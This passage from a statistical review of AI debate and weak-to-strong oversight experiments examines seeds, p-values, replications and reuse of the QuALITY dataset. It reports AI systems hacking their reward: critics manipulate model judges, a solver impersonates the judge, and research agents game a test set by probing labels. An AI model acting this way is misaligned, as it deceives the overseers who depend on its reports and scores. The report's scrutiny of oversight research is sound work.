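| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 500 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8% |
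| 10,000 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 40% |

When each method has only one training run, testing on more questions makes false positives far more common. Adding questions likewise made the error bar more misleading with one prompt and one pairing. Five runs tested on 500 questions give an estimate about as precise as one run tested on 10,000.

A single run per method gives no estimate of the spread between runs. Even three runs per method give only a rough estimate, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can't replace extra runs because checkpoints from the same run share the same chance effects from early in training.

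### Training on stories

Four projects have trained language models to debate or criticise before a model judge:

| Trained model | Judge | Task | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (2023) | Claude 2 | QuALITY | not stated |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | QuALITY | no repeats reported |
| Qwen3-30B (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself | competition mathematics | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | competition mathematics | 4 for debate, 3 for the baseline, 1 for the ceiling |

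Anthropic's Claude 2 project used debates in which each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Training rewarded the debaters for convincing the judge, and a second experiment also trained the judge to predict the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, that judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained without any arguments stayed at about 67%.

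The 4.6-point gain is probably real for this particular judge. If its verdicts changed on a fifth of the questions, the standard error is 2 points and p is about 0.02 (this report's calculation). But the gain came from training the judge. Accuracy didn't clearly rise with the strength of the debaters, the effect that debate training is supposed to produce. The write-up doesn't state the number of seeds.

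*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to find that training the debaters could make a judge more accurate. The researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, then kept it fixed while they trained the debater. During training, the debater wrote two versions of each speech, the judge scored the debates that followed from each version, and the debater became more likely to produce the version that scored better. On 433 questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the debater before this training (p < 10⁻⁶).

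That p-value can't come from one pair of verdicts per question. If the two debaters led to different verdicts on 20% of the questions, the standard error would be 2.1 points and p would be about 0.06. A p-value below 10⁻⁶ requires a standard error of about 0.8 points, or roughly 3,000 paired verdicts (this report's calculation). The test must therefore use repeated debates, several checkpoints, or a finer measure than right-or-wrong verdicts. None of these would capture variation between seeds. If the gain varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 4-point gain would have a p-value of about 0.05, however many debates the judge read.

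The paper's account of training describes no repeats with new seeds, and all the reported checkpoints come from the final round of training. This affects some of its comparisons more than others. The researchers trained one model to debate and another as a lone consultant, and evaluated the consultant in three ways:

| Evaluation | Trained model | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | consultant | 68% |
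| Two consultancies judged separately, then averaged | consultant | 72% |
| Two consultancies read side by side | consultant | 75% |
| Debate | debater | 77% |

The first three rows use the same trained model, so random variation in training largely cancels out when comparing them. The last step, from 75% to 77%, compares two separately trained models and could easily be due to the choice of seeds. The evidence that judges benefit from hearing both sides is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they benefit from debate training.

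The same caution applies to how the models changed during training. The debater's speeches ended up with 96% more quoted words, and the consultant's with 70% fewer. Debater checkpoints that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for the consultant was only 0.51. The researchers suspect that the consultant learned tricks that worked on one judge. That may be right, but the comparison is between one debater and one consultant, and the consultant might have found a different way to persuade in another run.

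An earlier stage of the project used single-turn debates and different debaters, based on Llama 2 and Mixtral. Debate and side-by-side consultancy were again about equally accurate (p = 0.38). But accuracy rose with the model's skill in both protocols, whereas in the final paper it rose only in debate. The finding that accuracy does not rise with skill in side-by-side consultancy is therefore less secure than the finding that the two protocols differ little in accuracy.

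The researchers sensibly chose the reward formula and learning rate by comparing how often the resulting debaters won, not by judge accuracy. Khan's team chose its prompts the same way.

### One seed on mathematics

The Qwen project switched from stories to competition mathematics, and from assigned answers to proposer-critic debate between two copies of one model. The main outcome is how often the proposer's solution is correct, because developers would deploy the proposer without the debate.

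The researchers compared two versions of this debate with a proposer trained without a critic, which they expected to do worst, and a proposer trained on the correct answers, which they expected to do best. With the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the results followed that order. When Qwen judged copies of itself, the four methods were hard to tell apart.

A correct prediction is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but this one could have come true by luck. If all four methods were equally good, the predicted best would finish first and the predicted worst last one time in 12. The chance of this happening with a second seed as well would be one in 144 (this report's calculation). A run of 100 steps contains 51,200 debates but is only one observation of its training method.

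The researchers described the runs as an illustration from a single seed, said they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline's, and warned against reading much into the result. Summaries can easily leave out such warnings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises the Qwen result as higher accuracy on mathematical reasoning, alongside debaters that learn to hack the judge, but doesn't mention that there was only one seed. Repeating the runs wouldn't have been very expensive. At about $250 per run, three seeds for each of four methods would cost around $3,000.

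The researchers' other finding is more convincing. As training went on, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that a solution was right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The critic exploited both judges, although the stronger one took longer to exploit.

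### Seven runs and a ceiling

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-replicated comparison so far. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Zachary Kenton also led the nine-task study of prompted debate.

In the baseline, a model called Alice solves mathematics problems, the judge votes eight times on whether the answer is correct, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, the same model also plays a critic called Bob, whose reward is the remaining share. The ceiling replaces the judge with an answer key. The baseline and debate use the correct answers only to measure results, not for training.

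The baseline Alice learned to write comments impersonating the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions after 30% of training and in nearly all of them after 60%. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, whereas accuracy in debate levelled off.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 seeds | 72.6% | 71.7% |
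| Debate | 4 variants | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The four debate runs each use a different setup. Three have different word limits for Bob (50, 100 and 150 words), and the fourth has a different prompt. Varying the settings along with the seed is reasonable for a claim about debate with some word limit, but it means no single version of debate has a replicate.

The paper gives a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak. To calculate it, Kenton and colleagues pooled the answers from all runs of each method and treated them as independent. The published intervals imply standard errors of 0.54 points for debate and 0.45 for the baseline, so

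z = (74.74 − 72.63)/√(0.54² + 0.45²) = 3.0

which reproduces the 0.9987 (this report's calculation). Variation between runs therefore plays no part in it. The researchers acknowledge that the figure is overconfident for another reason, which is that several answers to the same question are clustered. A design effect of 2.3 would bring z down to 1.96, though some of the clustering would cancel between the two methods.

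A test that respects the runs would compare four peaks with three. The paper doesn't print the seven values, and says only that debate runs varied about as much as baseline seeds. But the intervals also reveal roughly how many answers went into each peak, and so how much the peaks would scatter if seeds had no effect. Adding different amounts of seed variation to that scatter gives these p-values from a t-test (this report's calculation):

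| Standard deviation between seeds | Approximate p |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.04 |
| 0.5 points | 0.05 |
| 1 point | 0.10 |
| 2 points | 0.27 |

So the two-point advantage at the peak is plausible but unproven.

The researchers' method of choosing peaks adds some bias. For each run, they found the stretch of training with the best validation accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same validation answers, which favours stretches that scored well by chance. This may help debate, because a run that stays near its best for longer offers more stretches to choose from. For example, suppose one run has five separate stretches near its best and another has 20, and the noise in each stretch has a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be too high by about 1.2 points on average in the first run and 1.9 in the second. That 0.7-point difference would be a third of debate's advantage.

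Both the paper and a blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that debate recovers about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

This figure is very uncertain because the ceiling comes from one run. If a second run had peaked a point lower, the figure would have been 57%, and if it had peaked a point higher, 37%. Even without variation between seeds, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 79%. With a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, it widens to about 2% to 111% (this report's calculation). Kenton and colleagues expect the ceiling to vary less than the other methods because an answer key is more consistent than a judge, but one run can't confirm that.

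The researchers consider the stability of debate's accuracy more important than its peak, and the evidence for stability is better. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop the baseline, so its peak is of little practical use. The pooled curves and the paper's description of the runs suggest, but do not quite establish, that accuracy fell further in all three baseline runs than in any of the four debate runs. Such a clean split would have a 1 in 35 chance of occurring if the protocol made no difference. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also report that the baseline, a model trained alone against a judge, learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried.

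However, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Her solving therefore received very roughly an eighth as much training per step, and a baseline trained that gently might also have taken longer to start hacking. This confound probably isn't the whole explanation, since debate accuracy stopped rising after about 40% of training and contests between nearby checkpoints also suggested that learning had slowed by then. But the paper describes no baseline with the lower learning rate, which would be the obvious check.

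The paper's further experiments have less support because its list of runs covers only the main comparison. With a deliberately weakened judge, debate with a rebuttal from Alice did best, followed by debate without a rebuttal and then the baseline. If each method had one run and all were equally good, this order would occur by chance one time in six. The result is worth repeating with several seeds because it would be the first sign in these experiments that rebuttals help a model judge.

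### Critics that attack the judge

The Gemini critic, Bob, also learned to exploit its judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, Bob used bold text and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded only for winning.

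Two teams with different models and judges have seen critics learn to manipulate the judge. This finding has more independent support than any gain in accuracy from debate training. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, reports misaligned incentives in a third setup, where provers compete and an estimator evaluates their claims, even though the researchers had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

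The team chose the word limit that fixed the problem after seeing debate fail, so the published result describes a version of debate already adjusted to work. That is normal engineering, and the team also tried to improve the baseline. Those attempts didn't help, since showing the judge two solutions side by side made hacking faster and asking Alice for numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Still, we can't tell from the main comparison how often debate training would succeed for a team that hadn't yet found the right limit.

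It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that training the critic was essential. Another 2026 project used best-of-N selection instead of training, on code, puzzles and formal proofs. It found that optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked as well as optimising both, within the margin of error. The two projects differ in almost every respect, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

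### A ratio with a small denominator

Some training experiments use no debate. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and see whether the student outperforms its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the setup at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising systems that are smarter than they are. A third model, trained on correct labels, serves as the ceiling. The usual score is

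performance gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. If the teacher is at 60%, the student at 70% and the ceiling at 80%, the score is 0.5. The score is also 0.5 if they are at 74%, 75% and 76% respectively, but then a student result that is one percentage point higher or lower by chance changes the score to 1 or 0.

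If each of the three accuracies has a standard error of 1 point and the student is halfway to the ceiling, the intervals are roughly these (this report's calculation):

| Gap between teacher and ceiling | 95% interval for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 10 points | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 4 points | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| 2 points | −0.70 to 1.70 |

The last interval is only a rough guide, since the gap itself might be close to zero. Seed variation affects the teacher, the student and the ceiling, because all three come from training runs.

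Averaging the score across datasets can give too much weight to a dataset with a small gap. Suppose a student gains 10 points on each of two datasets with 20-point gaps, and loses 1 point on a third dataset with a 1-point gap. The three scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which average to zero. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 19/41, or 0.46, which is a much fairer summary.

### What EleutherAI could repeat

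Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. Adding a loss term that favored confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. No method worked in every setting, and results were particularly poor on the reward-model data.

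The researchers checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which could have led them to choose methods that suited those datasets by luck. To limit this, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end, which makes it less likely that the jump from half to 80% is a product of selection.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. Four of its 25 datasets were uninformative because every model was almost perfect on them. On all of the other 21, the student did better than its teacher. The basic effect therefore held up when a different group tested it with different models.

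The improvement from the confidence term is less certain. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI reports one-sided p-values of 0.135 from a t-test, which is based on the average gain, and 0.079 from a rank test. Counting only wins and losses gives 0.013 (this report's calculation). The p-values differ because each test treats the size of the gains differently, and the pattern suggests frequent small gains and a few larger losses. Choosing the win count after seeing all three p-values would mean picking the most favourable result. EleutherAI also tried two other changes to the training objective, and the win count's two-sided p-value of 0.027 is not significant after correcting for testing three changes.

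The post mentions no repeated seeds, but this comparison still accounts for variation between seeds. Each dataset had its own training runs, so random variation in training adds to the spread of gains across datasets, and the tests use that spread. Twenty-one datasets with one run each support a general claim better than one dataset with 21 runs, which would measure seed variation precisely but provide no measure of variation between datasets.

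These results don't refute the 80% figure because, as EleutherAI points out, the original experiments also showed little benefit from the confidence term with models of this size. The group's other ideas, such as retraining the student on its own improved labels or removing suspicious labels, didn't consistently beat ordinary training either. Independent work has confirmed that students can outperform weak teachers, but not that modified training methods reliably make students better still.

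### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for better methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student. Their best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

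The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. One agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also recovered individual test labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up.

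Selecting seeds probably wouldn't by itself raise the score from 0.23 to 0.97. If one method's scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 seeds would score about 0.13 above the method's average (this report's calculation), and the actual rise is nearly six times that. But repeating the selection over several generations could add more, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says that the team found and disqualified entries that gamed the setup in other ways. The agents also had far more attempts than the two people did, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better ideas from that of a longer search.

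One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, uses seeds more legitimately. It trains 16 models and combines their predictions, which averages out random variation between runs instead of picking the luckiest one. But if the ceiling was measured with a single model, as the usual setup implies, some of the method's score may come from combining models and not from better use of the teacher's labels.

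Tests on new datasets are more informative than the 0.97. The team took two of the agents' methods and applied them to checking mathematics and code, with new hyperparameters (training settings) but no changes to the methods. Anthropic gives these scores:

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method clearly transfers to mathematics. On code, it scored about twice as high as the best human-tuned method, but half as high as it had on chat. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on code, because it relied on the student's initial judgements, which were much weaker there. Choosing new settings for each dataset also gave the methods some help they wouldn't have had on a completely untouched test.

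The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify this method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that reached 0.97 remains untested at that scale. Anthropic, however, describes the experiment as a test of the agents' most effective method.

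## Independent replications, reused datasets and the rankings that held

EleutherAI's rerun of weak-to-strong training is one of the few independent replications of a scalable oversight experiment. Most outside replications of debate experiments are course projects with 15 to 50 questions. These are too small to settle much, but they show which results an outsider can reproduce in an afternoon.

### Forty questions for sixty dollars

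Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran Khan and colleagues' main experiment with their released code. GPT-4 Turbo played every role and answered 40 QuALITY questions under each protocol. The run took about four hours and cost around $60. The main change was that debaters and consultants used their first argument instead of the most persuasive of 16.

| Protocol | Right answers | Fleming | Khan and colleagues |
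|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 16 of 40 | 40% | 48% |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 13 of 40 | 32.5% | |
| Assigned consultancy, average | 52 of 80 | 65% | 54% |
| Debate | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 76% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 of 40 | 75% | |
| Judge who can read the story | 34 of 40 | 85% | 92.5% |

Fleming reports 57.5% for average consultancy, from 46 wins and 28 losses. But the two kinds of consultancy add up to 52 wins in 80, or 65%. The correction cuts debate's lead over consultancy from 25 points to 17.5, with a 95% interval from about +3 to +32 (this report's calculation, treating the protocols as unpaired). Debate's lead over the judge alone is 42.5 points, give or take 19. Debate therefore still ranks above both, though the size of its lead over consultancy is very uncertain.

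Consultancy did better here than in the original, which fits Khan's finding that consultants mislead judges more when researchers optimise them to persuade. Fleming also suggests that questions from the judge help only when the debaters are highly optimised, because debate scored 7.5 points lower with questions, but that is a difference of three verdicts, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

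Answer order may have affected the results. The judge gave 40 verdicts on 40 questions, so it saw each debate in only one order, and in the original project's single-order setting the correct answer always came first. If Fleming's script kept that setting, a judge that favours the first speaker would score too well. The judge was right only 40% of the time when it answered alone, so it showed no such preference there, but Kenton and colleagues found that position bias is often stronger in debate.

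Fleming had planned to use a Llama base model, which has had no honesty training, but couldn't get the modified code to work in time. That experiment would have been more valuable, because Khan and colleagues name honesty training as a limitation of their results.

### School mathematics again

Another outside team repeated part of Kenton and colleagues' study using GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that supplied one of the study's nine tasks. They generated 100 wrong answers with plausible-looking proofs, so that each question had a right and a wrong solution. Four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) then judged alone, with a consultant, and after a single-turn debate. Seven models took turns as debaters.

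Debate didn't consistently beat the judge alone, and it beat assigned consultancy only slightly. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. All three results agree with what Kenton and colleagues found on tasks without a hidden text, using mostly different models.

With 100 questions, though, the minimum detectable effect for one judge and one debater is again about 12 points. Adding judges and debaters averages out some noise but doesn't add questions. The repeat therefore makes a large benefit from debate unlikely on this task but doesn't rule out a useful benefit of five points.

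Debate's small lead over consultancy in the GSM8K repeat looks odd next to the results of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who also used 100 school mathematics problems. One of these researchers maintains the code for the repeat. On the converted scale used earlier, debate was more than 25 points ahead of consultancy in their benchmark, but only 3 to 5 points ahead of a single argument that the judge couldn't question. If the consultants in the repeat gave a single argument, the two results agree, and most of the 25 points came from how the benchmark set up its consultancy.

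The repeat also casts doubt on persuasiveness as a measure of a debater's strength. Judges disagreed about who was persuasive:

| Judge | Most persuasive debater | GPT-4o's rank out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 |

GPT-4o was one of the most capable debaters, yet no judge ranked it above fifth. The two GPT judges ranked the debaters in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. The correlation between the rankings by Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o was −0.36 (this report's calculation from the published orders). If two judges rank the debaters' strength so differently, a chart of accuracy against strength depends heavily on which judge supplied the ratings.

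### Other repeats and some nulls

*Debate with Sandbagging*, a project from a machine learning boot camp, tested two of Khan's findings in a single run on 15 QuALITY questions. GPT-4.1 mini judged debates between copies of itself and between copies of GPT-5 mini. The stronger debaters led to more correct verdicts, as Khan found. More rounds also helped, contradicting Khan's result. *Debate with Sandbagging* suggests that the newer judge handles long transcripts better.

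That may be true, but 15 questions are too few to show it. If a change of protocol corrects five verdicts and makes none wrong, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. A significant result needs a net gain of at least six verdicts out of 15, which is 40 percentage points.

*Arguing for the Truth?* is another course project. Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated Gemini 1.5 Pro before GPT-3.5 Turbo on 25 questions about Wikipedia articles and 25 exam questions, with each debate run twice. Judge accuracy was lower than in earlier studies, but the project had no judge-alone or consultancy baseline, so it doesn't test any ranking. In six of the 50 debates about Wikipedia articles, the judge gave "True" as the correct answer but declared the debater arguing for "False" the winner. The author counted the declared winner. Counting the stated answer instead could have moved accuracy on these debates by up to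 12 points, which is more than debate's lead over consultancy in most human studies.

Several debaters on the mathematics and physics questions also abandoned their assigned answers, and one told the evaluators that it had to acknowledge an incorrect argument. Such concessions can make a judge look more accurate than it is, and Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly to avoid them.

Research groups have reported larger null results. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate didn't meaningfully improve verdicts over a matched consultancy in either of two model families, GPT-5 (mini judged by nano) and Qwen3 (8B judged by 4B). This is the experiment with the faulty programming tests. Its other dataset was a set of ARC-AGI puzzles. The Qwen proposer solved only 6% of them, so a judge that rejected every solution would have been 94% accurate. Debate could hardly have improved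 on that, so a null result there is weak evidence about how well debate works.

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments with people in which neither of two simple protocols had an overall advantage. In the main experiment, participants did online research and became more confident in the AI system's answers, even the wrong ones. This suggests that letting judges check facts for themselves won't always protect them from trusting wrong answers. The paper doesn't compare debate with anything, and it warns against treating its results as evidence about scalable oversight in general.

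Researchers can also check an experiment by examining its code. *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* did this for a study from a neighbouring field, which had reported that training on human ratings teaches models to mislead people. In the one setting the reviewers tested, the effect in simulation came entirely from two undocumented features of the training setup, which they took to be bugs. They didn't repeat the experiments with people. Error bars and corrections for multiple tests would not have revealed this problem. Kenton and colleagues' nine-task study, the broadest in the field, has no public code, so outsiders can't check it for such mistakes in the same way.

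### Six projects, one set of stories

QuALITY's authors built it to test whether language models can understand long texts. Debate researchers have used it in six projects:

| Project | Judges | Questions | Taken from earlier projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | people who could read the story | 1,472 in the published single-turn data | |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | people | hard subset, 59% from the training set and 41% from the development set | |
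| Anthropic's Claude 2 project (2023) | Claude 2 | 500 held out | hidden story |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | models and people | 400 and 291 for models, 200 for people | consultancy baseline, automatic checking of quotations |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | models | 128 of Khan's 400 | questions, prompts, quotation checking |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* (2024) | fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 433 | consultancy baseline |

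The teams had sensible reasons for using the same data. The stories are too long to fit in a debate, and workers who read them had already marked which questions were clear and which wrong answer was most tempting. Common data also make results easier to compare. But all six projects share whatever is unusual about these stories. Kenton and colleagues also reused Khan's questions on this task, so if Khan's 400 happen to suit debate, their 128 probably do too.

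The supply of fresh questions is also limited. Khan and colleagues kept only science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts, and only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had got wrong. A person who has judged one question about a story already knows something about it, so they could use only one question per story. This left 200 questions for human judges. A new team using the same filters couldn't get the 256 judgements per protocol calculated earlier if each had to be about a different story.

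### Wrong labels

Some of QuALITY's official answers are wrong or arguable. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, how correct the official answer was. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time, probably wrong 1% and definitely wrong 2%. Counting an arguable question as a coin flip, the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. The real ceiling may be a little higher, since people can sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind.

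By coincidence, Khan's model judge also scored 92.5% when it could read the story. That accuracy was measured on a differently filtered set of questions, so it only loosely supports the estimate.

Wrong labels usually shrink the gap between protocols. On a mislabelled question, the better protocol leads the judge to the true answer more often and loses a point each time. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong and 10% of questions are coin flips under either protocol. Then

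measured gap = (1 − 0.10 − 2 × 0.03) × true gap = 0.84 × true gap

and a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.4 (this report's calculation). The ranking survives. It would reverse only if wrong labels outnumbered right ones among the clear questions. On QuALITY they don't, but in the programming dataset that Elasky and Nakasako used, a later review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. A flagged task doesn't always produce a wrong label, so debate may still have failed there for other reasons.

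The ceiling is a bigger obstacle for new protocols. Human judges in Khan's experiment reached 88% accuracy with debate. If the ceiling on those questions is 92.5%, a perfect protocol would beat debate by only 4.5 percentage points. Detecting that difference would take about 680 independent judgements per protocol (this report's calculation). Researchers can still use QuALITY to identify protocols that are worse than debate, but improvements over debate would be hard to detect.

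### Answers the judge may remember

Michael and colleagues point out that the stories are in the public domain, so they are probably in GPT-4's training data. This doesn't matter for debaters, who can read the story anyway, but a model judge that remembers the story no longer has the disadvantage the experiment depends on.

The judge-alone baseline is a partial check on whether the judge has memorized the answers. If a judge has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5c. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% alone in Khan's experiment. If that figure comes from the 400 questions, the upper end of its 95% interval is about 53%, so the judge had memorized at most about 6% of the answers. With 47 questions, the limit would be about 25%.

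But the wrong answers were chosen because they tempt readers, so a judge with no memory of the story may score below 50%, as Fleming's did. A judge that scores 48% could therefore still remember some of the story. A quotation in a debate might also remind the judge of a story when the question alone didn't. This would help the judge in both debate and consultancy, so it would inflate the lead of each over the judge alone more than it would change the gap between them.

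The risk grows with each new generation of models, which may have read the published questions, answers and debate transcripts as well as the stories. *Debate with Sandbagging* used a 2025 judge but did not report how well the judge did alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* handles the problem better by recording each judge's answer before the debate and measuring the change. Anything the judge already knew counts towards the starting score instead of the benefit from debate.

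### Choices tuned to one dataset

Researchers can also fit a protocol to a dataset without noticing, by keeping whichever version scores best. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions of a protocol on the same questions, and any two versions reach different verdicts on a fifth of the questions. The best score will be too high by about 2.4 points with 400 questions and 7 points with 47 (this report's calculation).

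Research on image recognition is fairly reassuring about the effects of a whole field reusing a test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two well-known test sets by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, not to years of reuse. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) analyzed more than a hundred machine learning competitions in a meta-analysis and found little sign that repeated submissions had led to overfitting on the test data.

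Rankings may therefore hold when a dataset is reused, even if the scores don't. Reuse is a greater risk for debate experiments than for image recognition, because they use hundreds of questions instead of tens of thousands of images. The inflation calculated above could erase a gap of 3 points, but it is far too small to erase one of 22. The image studies tested new pictures of the same kind, so they don't show that a ranking from science fiction carries over to mathematics. Khan's and Kenton's results suggest that some rankings don't carry over.

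### How separate the teams are

Samuel Bowman, who worked on all four early human studies, is also an author of QuALITY. So is Alicia Parrish, who led the first two studies. Ansh Radhakrishnan wrote up Anthropic's Claude 2 project and then worked on Khan's experiment. After their own study, Julian Michael and David Rein worked on the one that trained Llama 3 to debate. Khan's team also used Michael's human debate transcripts to fine-tune a debater.

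The study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind shares no authors with these papers, which makes it the most important outside test of debate, but it is still connected to the earlier work. Kenton and colleagues adapted Khan's prompts and thank Khan, Michael, Rein and others from those projects for help and feedback. Three of their nine tasks use QuALITY or GPQA, and Rein, Michael and Bowman co-wrote the GPQA paper. Engels and colleagues modelled their debate game on Kenton's.

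The more recent studies are further removed from the original work. Elasky and colleagues work at a different organisation and used their own protocol, code problems and puzzles. The studies of COVID-19 claims and of scientific discoveries kept the assigned-consultancy baseline but used new material and new judges. Gabriel Recchia, who co-wrote *Confirmation bias*, also worked on the 2026 paper by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. So a second group outside the original researchers now works on human oversight.

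Shared people are not evidence of bias, but shared choices produce shared errors. If the errors of k studies have a correlation of ρ with each other, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent studies. Six studies with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.4. Nobody knows the real correlation for the QuALITY projects, but *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Michael about his own result, includes the caveat that it covers only one domain.

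### Why counting significant results misleads

Zhang and colleagues cite the Michael, Khan and Kenton studies together for the finding that debate beats consultancy. A reader who counted the studies with a significant difference would count these as three in favour, although all three used QuALITY and two used some of the same questions.

Counting how many studies found a significant result is unreliable when the studies are small, even if they are fully independent. As calculated earlier, an experiment with 100 judgements per protocol has about a 42% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. The chance that a majority of teams get a significant result is 35% if five teams run the experiment, and about 21% if 25 do (this report's calculation). Adding more studies of this size makes the wrong conclusion more likely, because each one will probably miss the real effect.

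Averaging the measured gaps makes much better use of the evidence. The table lists the gaps between debate and assigned consultancy in the experiments with human judges for which this report has enough data. The standard errors in the first four rows include the modest design effects assumed in earlier sections (1.07 for Michael's two rows, 1.4 for Khan's and 1.9 for the COVID-19 study).

| Experiment | Gap in points | Standard error | Significant alone? |
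|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | +10.4 | 5.5 | no |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | −2.1 | 6.6 | no |
| Khan and colleagues | +10.0 | 2.9 | yes |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | +10.1 | 4.4 | yes |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | +10.5 | 5.9 | no |

Weighting each of the five gaps by 1 divided by its squared standard error gives an average of 9 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 13. Without Khan's experiment, which has the most weight, the average is 8 points, with an interval from 3 to 14. The gaps differ from each other no more than chance would explain. Simply counting significant results would make the evidence look mixed, because only two of the five gaps are significant individually.

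All of this is this report's own calculation. It leaves out the judgements about climate change, where the lead was presumably about 4 points, and any unpublished experiments. It also treats the studies as independent. It excludes the two null studies by Parrish and colleagues because they had no consultancy baseline, though a vote count would probably have included them as two results against debate.

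Counting comparisons also gives more weight to papers that run more tests. Kenton and colleagues' chart has 39 comparisons and Fleming's table has seven rows, but the number of comparisons is no guide to how much weight each study should get.

### The rankings

The verdicts below weigh the size of each effect, the number of separate teams and how well each study could have detected a difference.

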